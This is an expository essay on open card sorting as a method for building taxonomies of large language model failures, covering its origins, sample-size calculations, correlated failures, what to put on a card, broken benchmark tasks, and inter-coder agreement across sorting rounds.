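# Open card sorting for building taxonomies of model failures, and how reliable the results are

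## What open card sorting is and how it reached the study of model failures

Open card sorting is a way to group items without choosing the categories beforehand. People write each item on a card, put cards that seem alike into piles, and name each pile. Psychologists and website designers used the method to learn how other people organise what they know. Software engineering researchers then adopted it to make sense of large amounts of text, and some now use it to study the mistakes of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

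Most tests of such models end in a score, such as 88 tasks solved out of 100. The score doesn't show whether the 12 failures share a cause. To find out, someone has to read the wrong outputs, and after the first few dozen they need a way to keep the different kinds of error apart. Card sorting is one way to do this. It produces a failure taxonomy, which is a set of error categories with names and definitions, usually with broad categories above narrow ones. The categories depend on judgement, though, and two careful people can sort the same cards quite differently.

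### Seven wrong answers

Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. Seven attempts fail, and each becomes a card. (If the raw output runs to thousands of lines, a card may instead hold a short description of what went wrong.) Two people sort the cards separately, one by the cause of the failure and the other by what a user would see.

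| What the wrong answer does | Pile, by cause | Pile, by visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the word "distinct": for 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 | Misread the task | Wrong value |
| Returns −1 where the task asks for None | Misread the task | Wrong value |
| Prints the result and returns nothing | Misread the task | No value |
| Crashes on an empty list | Missed a special case | Crash |
| Starts its running maximum at 0, so it fails on negative numbers | Missed a special case | Wrong value |
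| Returns the second-smallest number | Faulty logic | Wrong value |
| Calls a list function that Python does not have | Invented a function | Crash |

Neither person has made a mistake. But of the 21 possible pairs among the seven cards, only one pair is together in both sorts: the answer that ignores "distinct" and the answer that returns −1.

Both of these are open sorts, because the sorters invented the piles and the names. In a closed sort, somebody fixes the categories in advance and the sorters only place cards in them. A hybrid sort starts from fixed categories but lets the sorters add new ones when a card fits nowhere. *Maintaining Smart Contracts on Ethereum* (2020), a study of programs that run on a blockchain, gives the same three definitions and adds that the piles in an open sort start out as narrow subcategories, which the sorters later group under broader headings. In the table,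 "misread the task" and "missed a special case" might both go under "understanding the task", and the other two causes under "writing the code", which would make a small failure taxonomy.

Before anyone else can use the categories, the sorters have to write a codebook with a definition of each category, rules for what belongs in it, and examples. An entry here might read "Misread the task: the code does something coherent that the task did not ask for. Include wrong return values for the missing case. Exclude crashes." *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a codebook for a closed sort of failures by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. It has four headings (understanding, approach, execution and infrastructure) with two categories under each, and a language model, GPT-4o, does the sorting. A card goes under "domain knowledge gap" if the answer to this question is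 yes: "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake?" The wording of such rules strongly affects where cards end up. Taken literally, this one would put nearly all seven cards in the table under "domain knowledge gap", since a competent programmer would have avoided those mistakes.

### From experts' knowledge to website menus

Fincher and Tenenberg (2005), in *Making sense of card sorting data*, follow earlier writers in tracing card sorts to the psychologist George Kelly's Personal Construct Theory. The theory holds that people categorise the world differently, but with enough in common to understand one another. On that view, a sort is evidence about the person who made it. This made sorting useful for knowledge elicitation, which means drawing out what experts know, including things they find hard to put into words, so that others can build it into a computer system. Rugg, Corbridge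 and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of sorting techniques in knowledge acquisition*, compared the sorting of objects, cards and on-screen labels in one domain and found no significant differences in the types of knowledge they drew out.

In the tutorial that later authors keep returning to, *The sorting techniques*, Rugg and McGeorge (1997) complained that sorting was widely used but had received little formal attention compared with rival interview methods. Their tutorial is associated with the repeated single-criterion sort, in which a participant sorts all the cards by one criterion, names the criterion and the piles, then sorts the cards again by another, until no more criteria come to mind. One person could therefore produce both columns of the table without having to choose between them. The number of criteria also gives a rough estimate of how much the participant knows about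 the domain.

The criterion a person uses first depends on their expertise. Fincher and Tenenberg recount an experiment by the psychologist Michelene Chi, who asked physics students and physics educators to group standard problems. The students grouped them by what the diagrams showed, such as pulleys or inclined planes, while the educators grouped them by the underlying principle, such as friction or gravity. Sorting wrong program outputs may have a similar problem, because a sorter who doesn't know the task well can still see that the code crashed but may not know why.

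Website designers adapted the technique to plan the structure of sites. Donna Maurer and Todd Warfel's *Card Sorting* (2004), a guide in the web magazine Boxes and Arrows, describes cards that carry the content of a planned site and participants who represent its future users. The piles they make suggest the site's menus. Maurer, writing as Donna Spencer, later published the 2009 book on card sorting that the blockchain study cites for its definition. The 2004 guide recommends an open sort for a new structure and a closed sort for adding content to an existing one. Wood and Wood's essay *Card Sorting* is stricter, recommending an open sort first and a closed sort afterwards to validate the result. Wood and Wood know of one project in which participants refused to continue because they could make no sense of the categories the designers had given them.

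All of this work depends on having many sorts of the same cards. Wood and Wood advise 25 to 30 participants. Maurer and Warfel accept seven to ten individuals but prefer five groups of three. Sanders, Fincher and colleagues (2005), in *A multi-institutional, multinational study of programming concepts using card sort data*, describe a much larger study, in which more than 20 researchers from four continents had 276 participants sort programming concepts, producing more than a thousand sorts.

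With that many sorts, an analyst can measure how much they differ. One way is to count, for every pair of cards, how many participants put them in the same pile. Cluster analysis turns those counts into a tree in which the most closely associated cards share a branch, and Wood and Wood describe the tree as essentially an average of everyone's piles. Another measure, the edit distance, is the number of cards that must move to turn one whole sort into another. For the two columns of the table, it is four cards out of seven. Fincher and Tenenberg report that Deibel and colleagues used it to compare students who had all named a pile something like "hard" or "difficult", and found little overlap in the cards inside, which showed that the students meant different things by the same word.

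Disagreement between participants is therefore also a finding. Maurer and Warfel say it can reveal content that participants did not understand, content that belongs in more than one place, and differences between types of user. Because designers repeat the exercise, they can also ask whether a second study would give the same result. For websites, *Cross-study Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method* (2019) reports fairly consistent results across studies.

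### One sort, by the researchers themselves

When card sorting moved into software engineering, researchers began doing the sorting themselves. In 2012 Andrew Begel and Thomas Zimmermann of Microsoft Research asked 1,500 of the company's engineers what they would like data scientists to investigate, and 203 people replied with 728 free-text questions. *Analyze This! 145 Questions for Data Scientists in Software Engineering* (Begel and Zimmermann, 2013) describes how the two made a card for each question (preparation), sorted the cards into groups with descriptive titles (execution), and built a hierarchy over the groups (analysis). They sorted together over several sessions until they agreed. They discarded 49 cards that contained no specific question and ended with 12 categories and 60 subcategories.

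For the technique they cite a chapter on card sorting in an encyclopedia of human-computer interaction, which links their method directly to website design. They also describe card sorting as a way to create mental models and derive taxonomies. In website design the mental model belongs to the participants, but here the engineers who wrote the cards never sorted them, so the piles reflect how two researchers understood what the engineers had written. In a second survey, 607 Microsoft engineers rated the importance of questions that the authors had distilled from the piles, but nobody asked them whether the piles were right.

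Zimmermann also described the method for a general audience in *Card-sorting*. The example is a survey that asks what stops a team from meeting its deadlines and receives hundreds of free-text answers, and card sorting is presented as the systematic way to turn those answers into themes. Later studies explicitly use the method. *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) applies the three phases to 779 developer questions about passwords and keys left in code. The method extends easily to a model's mistakes. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) treated each failed reasoning trace (the model's written record of its steps towards an answer) as a card, and sorted the cards until all six authors agreed.

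There are good reasons for the change. Maurer and Warfel found that more than 100 cards tire participants out, and their cards had only a few words each. A failure study may have hundreds of cards, and each may hold a whole program with pages of reasoning. It would be hard to find thirty outsiders who could understand them all, and expensive to keep them. The purpose also differs. A website designer wants to learn how users think, whereas researchers studying failures want to learn about the errors, and the sorters' habits of thought get in the way.

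A single agreed sort hides the variation between sorters. Suppose one author puts the answer that returns −1 under "misread the task" and a colleague puts it under "missed a special case", reasoning that a list with no second-largest number is a special case. If one of them gives way after discussion, the published taxonomy shows the card in one pile, and a reader cannot tell whether the choice was obvious or could easily have gone the other way. Maurer and Warfel's groups of three also had to negotiate a joint sort, but there were five groups whose results could be compared, so negotiation alone does not hide the variation.

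Some teams do sort separately at first. In the study of checked-in secrets, two authors worked independently and then settled their differences by "negotiated agreement". They dropped categories that did not suit the topic and combined similar ones, which left a merged taxonomy of 27 question categories and 13 answer categories for others to use.

Hybrid sorting has also spread to the study of software bugs. Macklon, Viggiato and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Testable HTML5 Canvas Issues*, studied bugs in the canvas, the part of a web page where programs draw graphics. Two authors independently labelled 332 bug reports using a starting set of categories drawn from two published taxonomies. Some reports were left unlabelled and the two often disagreed, so they sorted cards together to define the missing types.

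### Other names for similar work

Several other methods also sort text into named groups, though in principle the methods differ. In open coding, a coder writes short descriptive labels, called codes, for pieces of data without a prior list. The coder might give one of the seven answers two codes, "ignores 'distinct'" and "no check for empty list", but a card normally goes into only one pile.

Open coding is also the first stage of grounded theory, a research approach that the sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced in 1967. According to Wagner and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Analysing Text in Software Projects*, open coding continues until saturation, the point at which further data yield nothing new. Analysts then link the codes, for instance as cause and consequence (axial coding), and look for one core category that ties them together (selective coding). The goal is a theory that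 others can test, and the analysts may change their interview questions as the theory takes shape. A study that stops at a list of error types has completed only the first stage. Card sorting can be part of a grounded theory project. *Making it tangible* (2018) describes hybrid sorts as an activity within interviews, with a grounded theory study as its example.

Thematic analysis looks for patterns of meaning across a body of text. Third Bit's *Thematic Analysis* teaches software engineers Braun and Clarke's six steps: reading everything, coding short segments, grouping the codes into candidate themes, checking the themes, defining them and writing them up. The lesson acknowledges that the analysis depends on the researcher's judgment and that two researchers may find different themes in the same data. To make an affinity diagram, a workshop tool Jiro Kawakita devised in the 1960s, a team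 writes ideas on notes and groups them until no notes are left over. To an observer, such a workshop would look much like Begel and Zimmermann's sessions.

Researchers often use these names for nearly the same procedure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) reports "open coding" of 705 problems that users had with open-source language models. The team labelled 50 of them as a pilot, discussed the discrepancies until everyone agreed, and arrived at a hierarchy with five broad root causes and 27 specific ones. If the problems were called cards, this could be a description of card sorting. The habit of using different names is older than language models. In a comment under Maurer and Warfel's guide, Professor Coxon, who wrote a monograph on sorting data, was astonished that anthropologists with their "pile sorts", social scientists with their "free sorts" and web designers seemed to know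 nothing of one another. Because the name in a methods section is a poor guide to the procedure, it is more useful to check what counted as one item, whether an item could carry several labels, and whether people sorted alone before they talked.

### What people want a taxonomy for

The most obvious use of a taxonomy is to diagnose what goes wrong, followed closely by choosing a remedy. For example, Abdollahi and colleagues gave models a tool to help with the failures in their "computation errors" category and corrected 58% of them. Macklon and colleagues wanted their taxonomy to guide the development of test tools, since different types of bug need different tests. They found that visual problems made up 35% of the issues and performance problems only 5%.

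The best way to sort the cards depends on what the piles are for. Someone who wants to improve the model's instructions needs the table's sort by cause, because clearer wording might help with every card under "misread the task". Someone building an automatic filter for bad answers would do better with the sort by visible effect, because running the code catches every crash, whatever the cause.

Researchers also use taxonomies to compare models, because two models with equal scores may fail in different ways. These comparisons depend on the size of each pile, so small sorting decisions can change the conclusion. Sorted by cause, the seven answers include three misreadings of the task and two missed special cases. A reasonable colleague might move the answer that returns −1 from the first pile to the second, which would make missed special cases the model's main weakness.

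## Choosing the failures and preparing the cards

Before sorting, someone has to decide which failures to read, how many, and how much of each to put on a card. An error missing from the cards can't become a category, and an error that appears thirty times because thirty attempts failed on the same task may look more common than it is.

### How many failures to read

Failure studies often take their sample size from a formula used in opinion polls. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, had 1,997 faulty programs from three code-writing models, more than they could read. They calculated that 323 would be enough for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence. The calculation starts by treating the supply of failures as endless:

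n₀ = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the share of failures that belong to some category. Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers set it to 50%, which gives the largest sample. The result is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384. A finite-population correction then lowers the number, because a sample from a small population leaves less of it unread:

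n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

With N = 1,997 this gives 322.3, which rounds up to 323. Tambon and colleagues read 333.

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from 329 software issues that at least one of three repair tools had failed to solve. It sampled 150 at random and reported the same confidence level and margin of error. But for 329 issues, the formula gives a required sample of 178. A sample of 150 has a slightly wider margin, about 5.9%.

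If 30% of the sampled cards fall under "misread the task", a 5% margin means the share among all the failures is probably between 25% and 35%. This margin applies to one share at a time, measured over the whole sample. Tambon and colleagues balanced their sample over three models, so each model has about 111 cards and a margin of roughly nine percentage points. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to choose 192 failures, but equates the confidence level and margin with "p-value < 0.05". A p-value comes from a hypothesis test and has no role in this calculation.

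The formula also assumes the categories are already known, so a team can't use it to work out how many cards it needs to find them. To estimate that number, suppose an error type makes up a share p of all failures. Each randomly drawn card misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent cards include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Error type's share of failures | 50 cards | 150 cards | 333 cards |
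|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 28% |

(The odds improve a little when the sample is a large part of a small population. If three of the 329 issues showed a certain error, 150 random draws would catch at least one of them 84% of the time.)

The 96% figure overstates the chance of identifying a rare error type, since sorters rarely create a category for a single odd card. If they need three similar cards, a sample of 333 has a 65% chance of including enough examples of a 1% error type, and a sample of 150 has only a 19% chance. There may also be many rare types. If ten types each make up 1% of failures, a sample of 333 has about a 70% chance of containing all ten, and a sample of 150 has less than a 10% chance.

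Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used real data to measure how many types of failure appear in samples of different sizes. They had traces of 3,211 failed debates, in which several language models discuss a question over a number of rounds, and a finished taxonomy with 26 labels at its finest level. They drew random samples of the traces and counted the labels that appeared. Fifty traces contained every broad category but only 80.8% of the fine labels. The figure rose to 91.9% with 200 traces, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000. Some of the missing labels were extremely rare, such as sycophancy, which occurred in one trace out of 3,211.

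These numbers are probably optimistic for a team that starts without labels. The samples came from traces that already had labels, so a label counted as found if one sampled trace had it, even if someone reading that trace would not have thought of the category. A trace could also have several labels, which gave each label more chances to appear. Still, the result for broad categories suggests that a team can find the main divisions with few cards and needs hundreds mostly for the details.

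Practitioners are often told to start with at least 100 traces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this number is a protocol choice not based on measurement. By the formula above, 100 independent cards have a 63% chance of including a 1% error type. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a rare error can do. A team that wants a 95% chance of seeing such an error at least once needs to read 299 cards.

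### Repeated failures on the same task

Both calculations assume that the cards are independent, but they often aren't. The benchmark that Tambon and colleagues used contains ten attempts by each of three models at every programming task, so a single task can supply up to 30 failures. If the task's description is easy to misread, most of the 30 may contain the same mistake. The later ones add little new information, but each still counts as a separate card in both calculations.

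Survey researchers have a correction for this. *GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, gives it as Kish's design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

In a failure study, n̄ is the average number of cards per task, and ρ measures how similar cards from the same task are, from 0 (no more similar than cards from different tasks) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of cards divided by the design effect.

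In the study of reasoning traces by Abdollahi and colleagues, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet made 127 wrong predictions on one set of ordinary inputs, and these came from 74 programs. If failures on the same program always had the same cause, the 127 cards would be only as informative as 74 independent ones, and the chance of finding an error type that makes up 1% of failures would fall from 72% to 52%. If ρ were 0.5, they would be as informative as about 94 independent cards.

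Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions both got wrong and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. One pair with no publicly known connection did so on 99.87% of these questions. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so pooling the failures of several leading models may produce many near-duplicates.

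Standard methods can adjust the margins of error for related results. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group of perfectly correlated results as one observation. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related items instead of single items. Neither method works well with few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

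A simpler remedy when the goal is to discover categories is to sample tasks first and take one failure from each, then read the remaining failures to see whether the model fails the same task in different ways. With this method, a task the model fails in all ten attempts counts the same as one it fails once. That suits a study of what makes tasks hard, but someone who wants to know which errors users will meet most often should keep all the failures and also report the number of distinct tasks.

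### Random, stratified and single-model samples

In a simple random sample, every failure on the list has the same chance of selection. In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) examined 120 articles from leading software engineering journals and conferences and identified 204 sampling steps. Only 6.4% of these steps used simple random sampling, while 73% used purposive sampling, in which researchers choose items because they suit the study.

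Baltes and Ralph don't consider purposive sampling inferior in general, and they warn against treating "random" as another word for "representative". A small random sample can be lopsided by chance, and a random sample of any size can inherit the bias of the list it was drawn from. The 329 issues in the study by Liu and colleagues all come from a benchmark of Python projects, so a researcher who read every one would still learn little about failures in other programming languages.

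A stratified sample divides the failures into groups, for instance by model or difficulty, and draws at random within each, so that small groups get enough cards. Suppose model A produced 900 failures and model B produced 100, and one error type accounts for 10% of B's failures but never occurs in A's. That error type makes up 1% of the total, so 150 cards drawn at random from all the failures would include it about 78% of the time. Drawing 75 cards from each model would almost certainly include it.

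However, raw counts from a balanced sample don't show how common each error type is among all failures. Suppose another error type makes up 10% of A's failures and 50% of B's. Its true share is 14%, but a sample with equal numbers from each model would put it at about 30%. The analyst can correct this by weighting each model's result by its total number of failures. Such a correction is difficult for the robot study, because the researchers chose failures at random while also trying to maximise the variety of models and tasks. That probably helped them find categories, but the margin of error they had calculated no longer applies, because each failure's probability of being selected is unknown.

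A team can also build its categories from one model's failures and then apply them to all the other models' failures, which is called seeding. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* for Cangjie, a programming language released in 2024. Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 tasks in two formats: text-to-code, where the model gets a description of the program, and code-to-code, where it also gets a working Python version to translate. They tested six models with five methods, from a bare request to an agent that could read documentation and run the compiler.

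The team started the taxonomy with 788 failed GPT-5 programs, all from the text-to-code format. They say GPT-5 made the widest range of errors, while weaker models mostly got stuck on syntax borrowed from other languages. Leaving out the Python versions let them trace an error to a gap in the model's knowledge of Cangjie. The first author grouped the failures by recurring surface patterns, merging and splitting groups until every large cluster had a label. The six resulting categories were foreign syntax, misuse of libraries, type errors, duplicate definitions, runtime exceptions and logic errors. The team added a seventh for programs that timed out, then had two language models apply the list to nearly 11,000 failures.

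Using all five methods was a good decision, because the mix of errors differed greatly between them. In the text-to-code format, foreign syntax caused 83.9% of failures after a bare request but only 30% when the prompt included a short guide to Cangjie's syntax. Duplicate definitions made up 8.9% of failures with the guide but none of the 1,414 failures without it, so a team sampling only bare requests would have missed the category.

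The choice of a single model and format is harder to defend. The pass rates in the paper imply that the 788 cards are all of GPT-5's text-to-code failures, so they come from at most 248 tasks, an average of more than three cards per task. More importantly, an error that appears only when a model translates from Python, or only in another model's work, could not become a category. The labelling models had to choose exactly one of the seven categories, with no "other" option, so a new kind of error would have been put in the closest category and gone unnoticed. A safeguard that takes little work is to read a small random sample from every model and format that the seed left out, with "none of these" allowed as an answer.

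Some successes belong in the sample too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including apparent successes where the system skipped its checks or succeeded only after an unexplained retry. Including successes also shows whether an error is associated with failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. In the failed debates alone, reasoning errors (35%) and persistent use of a wrong framing (60%) would both have looked like causes of failure. But reasoning errors were equally common in the successful debates, whereas persistent use of a wrong framing appeared in 8% of them.

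### What a card should hold

A card for a short program can hold the whole program. An agent's run may take dozens of steps, so someone has to choose what to put on the card, and that choice can decide which pile the card joins. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer's command line and read the output. They collected 3,843 completed runs by seven models, each connected to the command line through three different programs. To compare all 21 combinations of model and program on the same tasks, they kept only the 89 tasks that had a run from each combination. After they removed a few unusable runs, 1,794 remained, of which 1,184 had failed.

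For each failed run, the annotators marked three moments. The decisive error is the step that determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign is the first evidence, such as an error message, that the run had gone wrong. The median positions were about steps 7, 12 and 16, respectively, in runs with a median length of 27 steps.

In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a folder managed by the version-control program Git. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without a message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. Git did not report until step 23 that this was not one of its folders. The table shows how the same run might look on four cards.

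| What the card holds | What the sorter sees | Likely pile |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | A site in the wrong folder and an error message from Git | Git error |
| Full trace | Every command, reply and comment | Depends on which step the sorter notices |
| Decisive error | The agent treats an empty reply as proof of success | Unchecked assumption |
| Reviewer's summary | "The agent never confirmed where it was working" | Missing check |

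Final outputs are quick to read, and a compiler or test can often supply the evidence. But outputs show symptoms, and an early symptom can hide later ones. Cheng and colleagues classified each program by the first failure they observed. A program that doesn't compile can't be tested, so any logic errors in it go undetected. The low share of logic errors in their results, 4% in the text-to-code format, therefore doesn't mean the logic was otherwise sound.

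Zhao and colleagues labelled the cause at the decisive error. They attributed 57.9% of failures to the agent ignoring or misreading information it already had. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. Sorting by the last error message would have put many of these cases in other piles. They began collecting the runs in May 2025, so the percentages describe models of that time.

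The decisive error can come after the first mistake. Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error, so a rule to label the first wrong step would often pick something harmless. To find the decisive error, the reader has to go to the end of the run, work backwards, and judge what would have happened without that error. Abdollahi and colleagues recorded failures at two levels. They noted the program statement where the model's reasoning first departed from the real execution, and separately described why the trace as a whole went wrong. They used only the descriptions for the card sort. They used the statements to see where in a program models tend to make mistakes.

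Summaries make long traces manageable, but whoever writes them is already starting to sort the failures. In the robot study, two experts watched videos of each failure and explained it in their own words, and the first author built the initial taxonomy from those explanations. Pitre and colleagues had a language model write the cards and suggest short tags for each. The model's instructions included "premature consensus" and "answer drift" as examples of good tags, and both became categories in the final taxonomy. Premature consensus was one of the largest, covering 1,913 of the 3,211 traces.

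The category may still be valid, because when people described 200 of the failures without seeing the taxonomy, 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of its fine labels. But giving the model example tags may have affected how often it used them. If cards hold summaries, it is sensible to link each card to its full trace and to have someone sort a few dozen failures from the original traces.

Shortening a trace can also hide what a reviewer needs to judge it. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked native speakers of eleven languages to judge models' solutions to mathematical word problems. The speakers disagreed with the automatic grader about whether an answer was correct in only four cases, all of which involved incomplete text. In two of them, the solution had been cut at about 4,000 characters when the review copies were prepared, so the reviewer never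 saw the final answer. If a card has to be shorter than the trace, it should at least keep the task, the reference answer and the end of the output, and mark every cut.

### When the benchmark is at fault

Some failures on the list are caused by the task or its grading rather than by the model. The task may leave out necessary information, the test may reject correct answers, or the reference answer may be wrong. Cards for these failures are especially harmful to a taxonomy because they tend to come in groups. One broken task can make every model fail, which gives the sorters a pile of similar cards that looks like a shared weakness.

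Beesetty found a clear example in a set of word problems machine-translated from English. One problem asks what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs have "13 puppies with spots" each, 702 in total. With those included, 801 of the 900 puppies have spots, so the reference answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations say only "13 puppies", so a reader has no reason to count Ibrahim's puppies as spotted, which leaves 99 out of 900, or 11%.

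In most of the Bengali and Chinese solutions, the models reasoned at length and reached the answer that the damaged text supports, but the grader marked them wrong. The automatic inspector usually classified these solutions as cases where a model notices a necessary detail and then drops it, a label that native speakers applied far less often. The deleted words affected two versions of the problem in two languages. With twelve models, this produced 46 cards, and a sorter could have put all of them in a pile about careless reasoning.

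The warning sign was that all twelve models scored 0.0% on that part of the test in both languages, although they got 30.6% of the other Chinese problems right. A task that every model fails should be checked before its failures become cards. It shouldn't be discarded automatically, because it may simply be hard, and discarding all such tasks would also remove the errors that all models share. To check a task, someone can solve it from the exact text the model received, without looking at the reference answer. If a careful person reaches the model's answer, the task is probably broken.

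Beesetty also tried a test for translations that takes less work, which compares the numbers in each language version. It found a Chinese problem in which all the apartments in each complex were vacant instead of eight, which changed the correct answer from 40 to 500. It missed the error in the puppy problem, because the translators had kept every number and left out only the mention of spots. The test also raised false alarms, for instance because Bengali has its own digits. Beesetty found no automatic method that reliably detects a missing description, so somebody who knows the language has to compare the translation with the source.

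Other teams remove doubtful tasks before they draw the sample. Liu and colleagues used a collection of 500 software issues that professional developers had already screened for unclear descriptions and misleading tests. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that their tests accepted correct solutions and rejected deliberately broken ones. Tambon and colleagues left out tasks that depended on other code in the same project, because the short descriptions often lacked information that even a human programmer would need.

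These exclusions can remove real weaknesses along with the faults. Much everyday programming depends on other code in a project, and the taxonomy of Tambon and colleagues doesn't cover how models fail at it. Zhao and colleagues dropped runs that timed out or ended abnormally, so an agent that wasted its time until it reached the limit would leave no card. It is better to write the exclusion rule before sorting and apply it to successes as well as failures. Cards that later turn out to be faulty can go into a separate "benchmark fault" pile. Reporting their number lets readers compare the shares with and without them.

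## Sorting in rounds until the categories settle

Sorting usually proceeds in rounds. Two people separately read a first batch of cards and give each card a provisional label. They compare labels and write a first codebook. Then they read more batches, revise the codebook when a card doesn't fit, and recheck any earlier cards the revision affects. They also settle the cards they still disagree about. When new batches stop producing new categories, they treat the taxonomy as complete.

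Tambon and colleagues labelled their 333 faulty programs in this way and published the results of each round. Two senior PhD students did the labelling, and a third author with ten years of research experience broke ties. The team called its method open coding, but the steps match those of a card sort except that a program could have several labels, as 38% eventually did.

### The first codebook

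The two coders began with a pilot batch of 33 programs. Each read all 33 alone and made up labels for them. The whole team then compared the labels, resolved the conflicts and merged labels with the same meaning, which left eight categories.

Coders read alone at this stage so that they don't influence each other. If one coder attributes the function returning −1 to a misreading of the task, the other is likely to do the same, and the team never learns that the second coder would have called it a missed special case. Reading separately also exposes oversights, since one coder may notice a line that the other skipped.

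Coders in a pilot have no common vocabulary, so they have to talk to find out whether their labels mean the same thing. One may write "wrong value when there is no answer" and the other "ignores the instruction about None". Tambon and colleagues count 26 agreements in their pilot, and some of these probably depended on the coders deciding that two differently worded labels were equivalent.

Labellers can also work together first and separately afterwards. *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) examined 492 programs written by three models for weaknesses of any kind, from wrong logic to slow or unreadable code. Two labellers sorted the first 196 together, discussing each one until they agreed, and produced 5 categories with 18 subcategories. They then labelled the other 296 separately. The discussions presumably gave them a similar understanding of the categories, which helps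 when people work apart. But nobody knows how either of them would have sorted the first 196 alone. Their agreement on the later programs shows that two people can apply a scheme they built together, which is easier than arriving at similar categories independently.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* combines the two approaches. Two annotators each coded a random fifth of the 705 user reports alone, then grouped their codes into a hierarchy together. They tested the hierarchy on other reports until nothing new turned up. For the final labelling, the team assigned each report to two randomly chosen annotators, who worked independently. With more than two annotators, random pairing also exposes unwritten habits that can pass for agreement in a fixed pair, because those habits lead to conflicts when partners change.

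Abdollahi and colleagues sorted 1,716 failures from four models into nine categories. Three authors first noted independently where and why the reasoning went wrong. Three more reviewed these notes and resolved disagreements by consensus, and then all six sorted the failures together.

With six people in the discussion, somebody is likely to notice a misread trace or a vague category. However, the paper gives no agreement figure, which could have been calculated from the separate notes made in the first stage. It's also unclear whether the three authors each read every trace or divided the traces among themselves, and the limitations section mentions two independent reviewers instead of three. Readers therefore can't tell how many people judged a given failure before the discussion began.

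### Six more batches

Tambon and colleagues divided the remaining 300 programs into six batches of 50. For each batch, the two coders again labelled every program separately, this time using the codebook, and then met with the rest of the team to go through the conflicts.

| Round | Programs | Agreements | Conflicts | Agreement rate | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 33 | 26 | 7 | 79% | 8 |
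| 1 | 50 | 37 | 13 | 74% | 1 (wrong attribute) |
| 2 | 50 | 42 | 8 | 84% | 1 (non-prompted consideration) |
| 3 | 50 | 34 | 16 | 68% | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 37 | 13 | 74% | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 43 | 7 | 86% | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | 39 | 11 | 78% | 0 |
| Total | 333 | 258 | 75 | 77.5% | 10 |

"Wrong attribute" means the code uses a property or function that an object doesn't have. "Non-prompted consideration" means the model adds a step nobody asked for, such as sorting a list before returning it, that makes the program fail.

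(The text of the paper puts overall agreement at 78.2%, slightly above the 77.5% that follows from the table. No whole number of programs out of 333 gives 78.2%, so it may be a slip or come from a different way of counting. The difference is too small to matter.)

The coders' agreement rate moved between 68% and 86% without rising steadily as they gained experience and the codebook improved. They disagreed on 21% of the programs up to the end of round 2 and on 23.5% of those after it, so there is no sign of improvement. Chance could explain the ups and downs, because if the true agreement rate stayed at 77.5%, about 95% of batches of 50 would fall between 66% and 89%. The list of categories stopped growing after round 2, but deciding which ones applied to a program remained about as difficult as before.

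One possible reason is that a longer list and the freedom to give a program several labels both create more ways to disagree. The meetings may also have settled individual programs without producing a rule that would decide similar ones. To check for this, a team can write down after each meeting which sentence of the codebook would have prevented each conflict. If no such sentence exists, someone should add it before the next batch.

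Working separately is most useful in these later batches. The coders now share a vocabulary, so a conflict points to an unclear definition or a careless reading, and the team can count conflicts from one round to the next. If both coders enter labels in the same document, neither should see the other's labels until both have finished the batch.

### Going back to earlier cards

New cards change how people understand the old ones. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine experienced developers graded a language model's outputs while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they couldn't say what those criteria were until they had done some grading.

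Some developers wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two had required that all the names a model extracted from a text be proper nouns. After seeing how often outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of the two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

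That last response is understandable, but it keeps a standard the grader no longer believes in. It is better to change the standard and regrade the earlier outputs, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of exams. The study was small and its sessions were short, so the participants might have settled on firm criteria with more time. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that this is doubtful, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs could prompt new changes.

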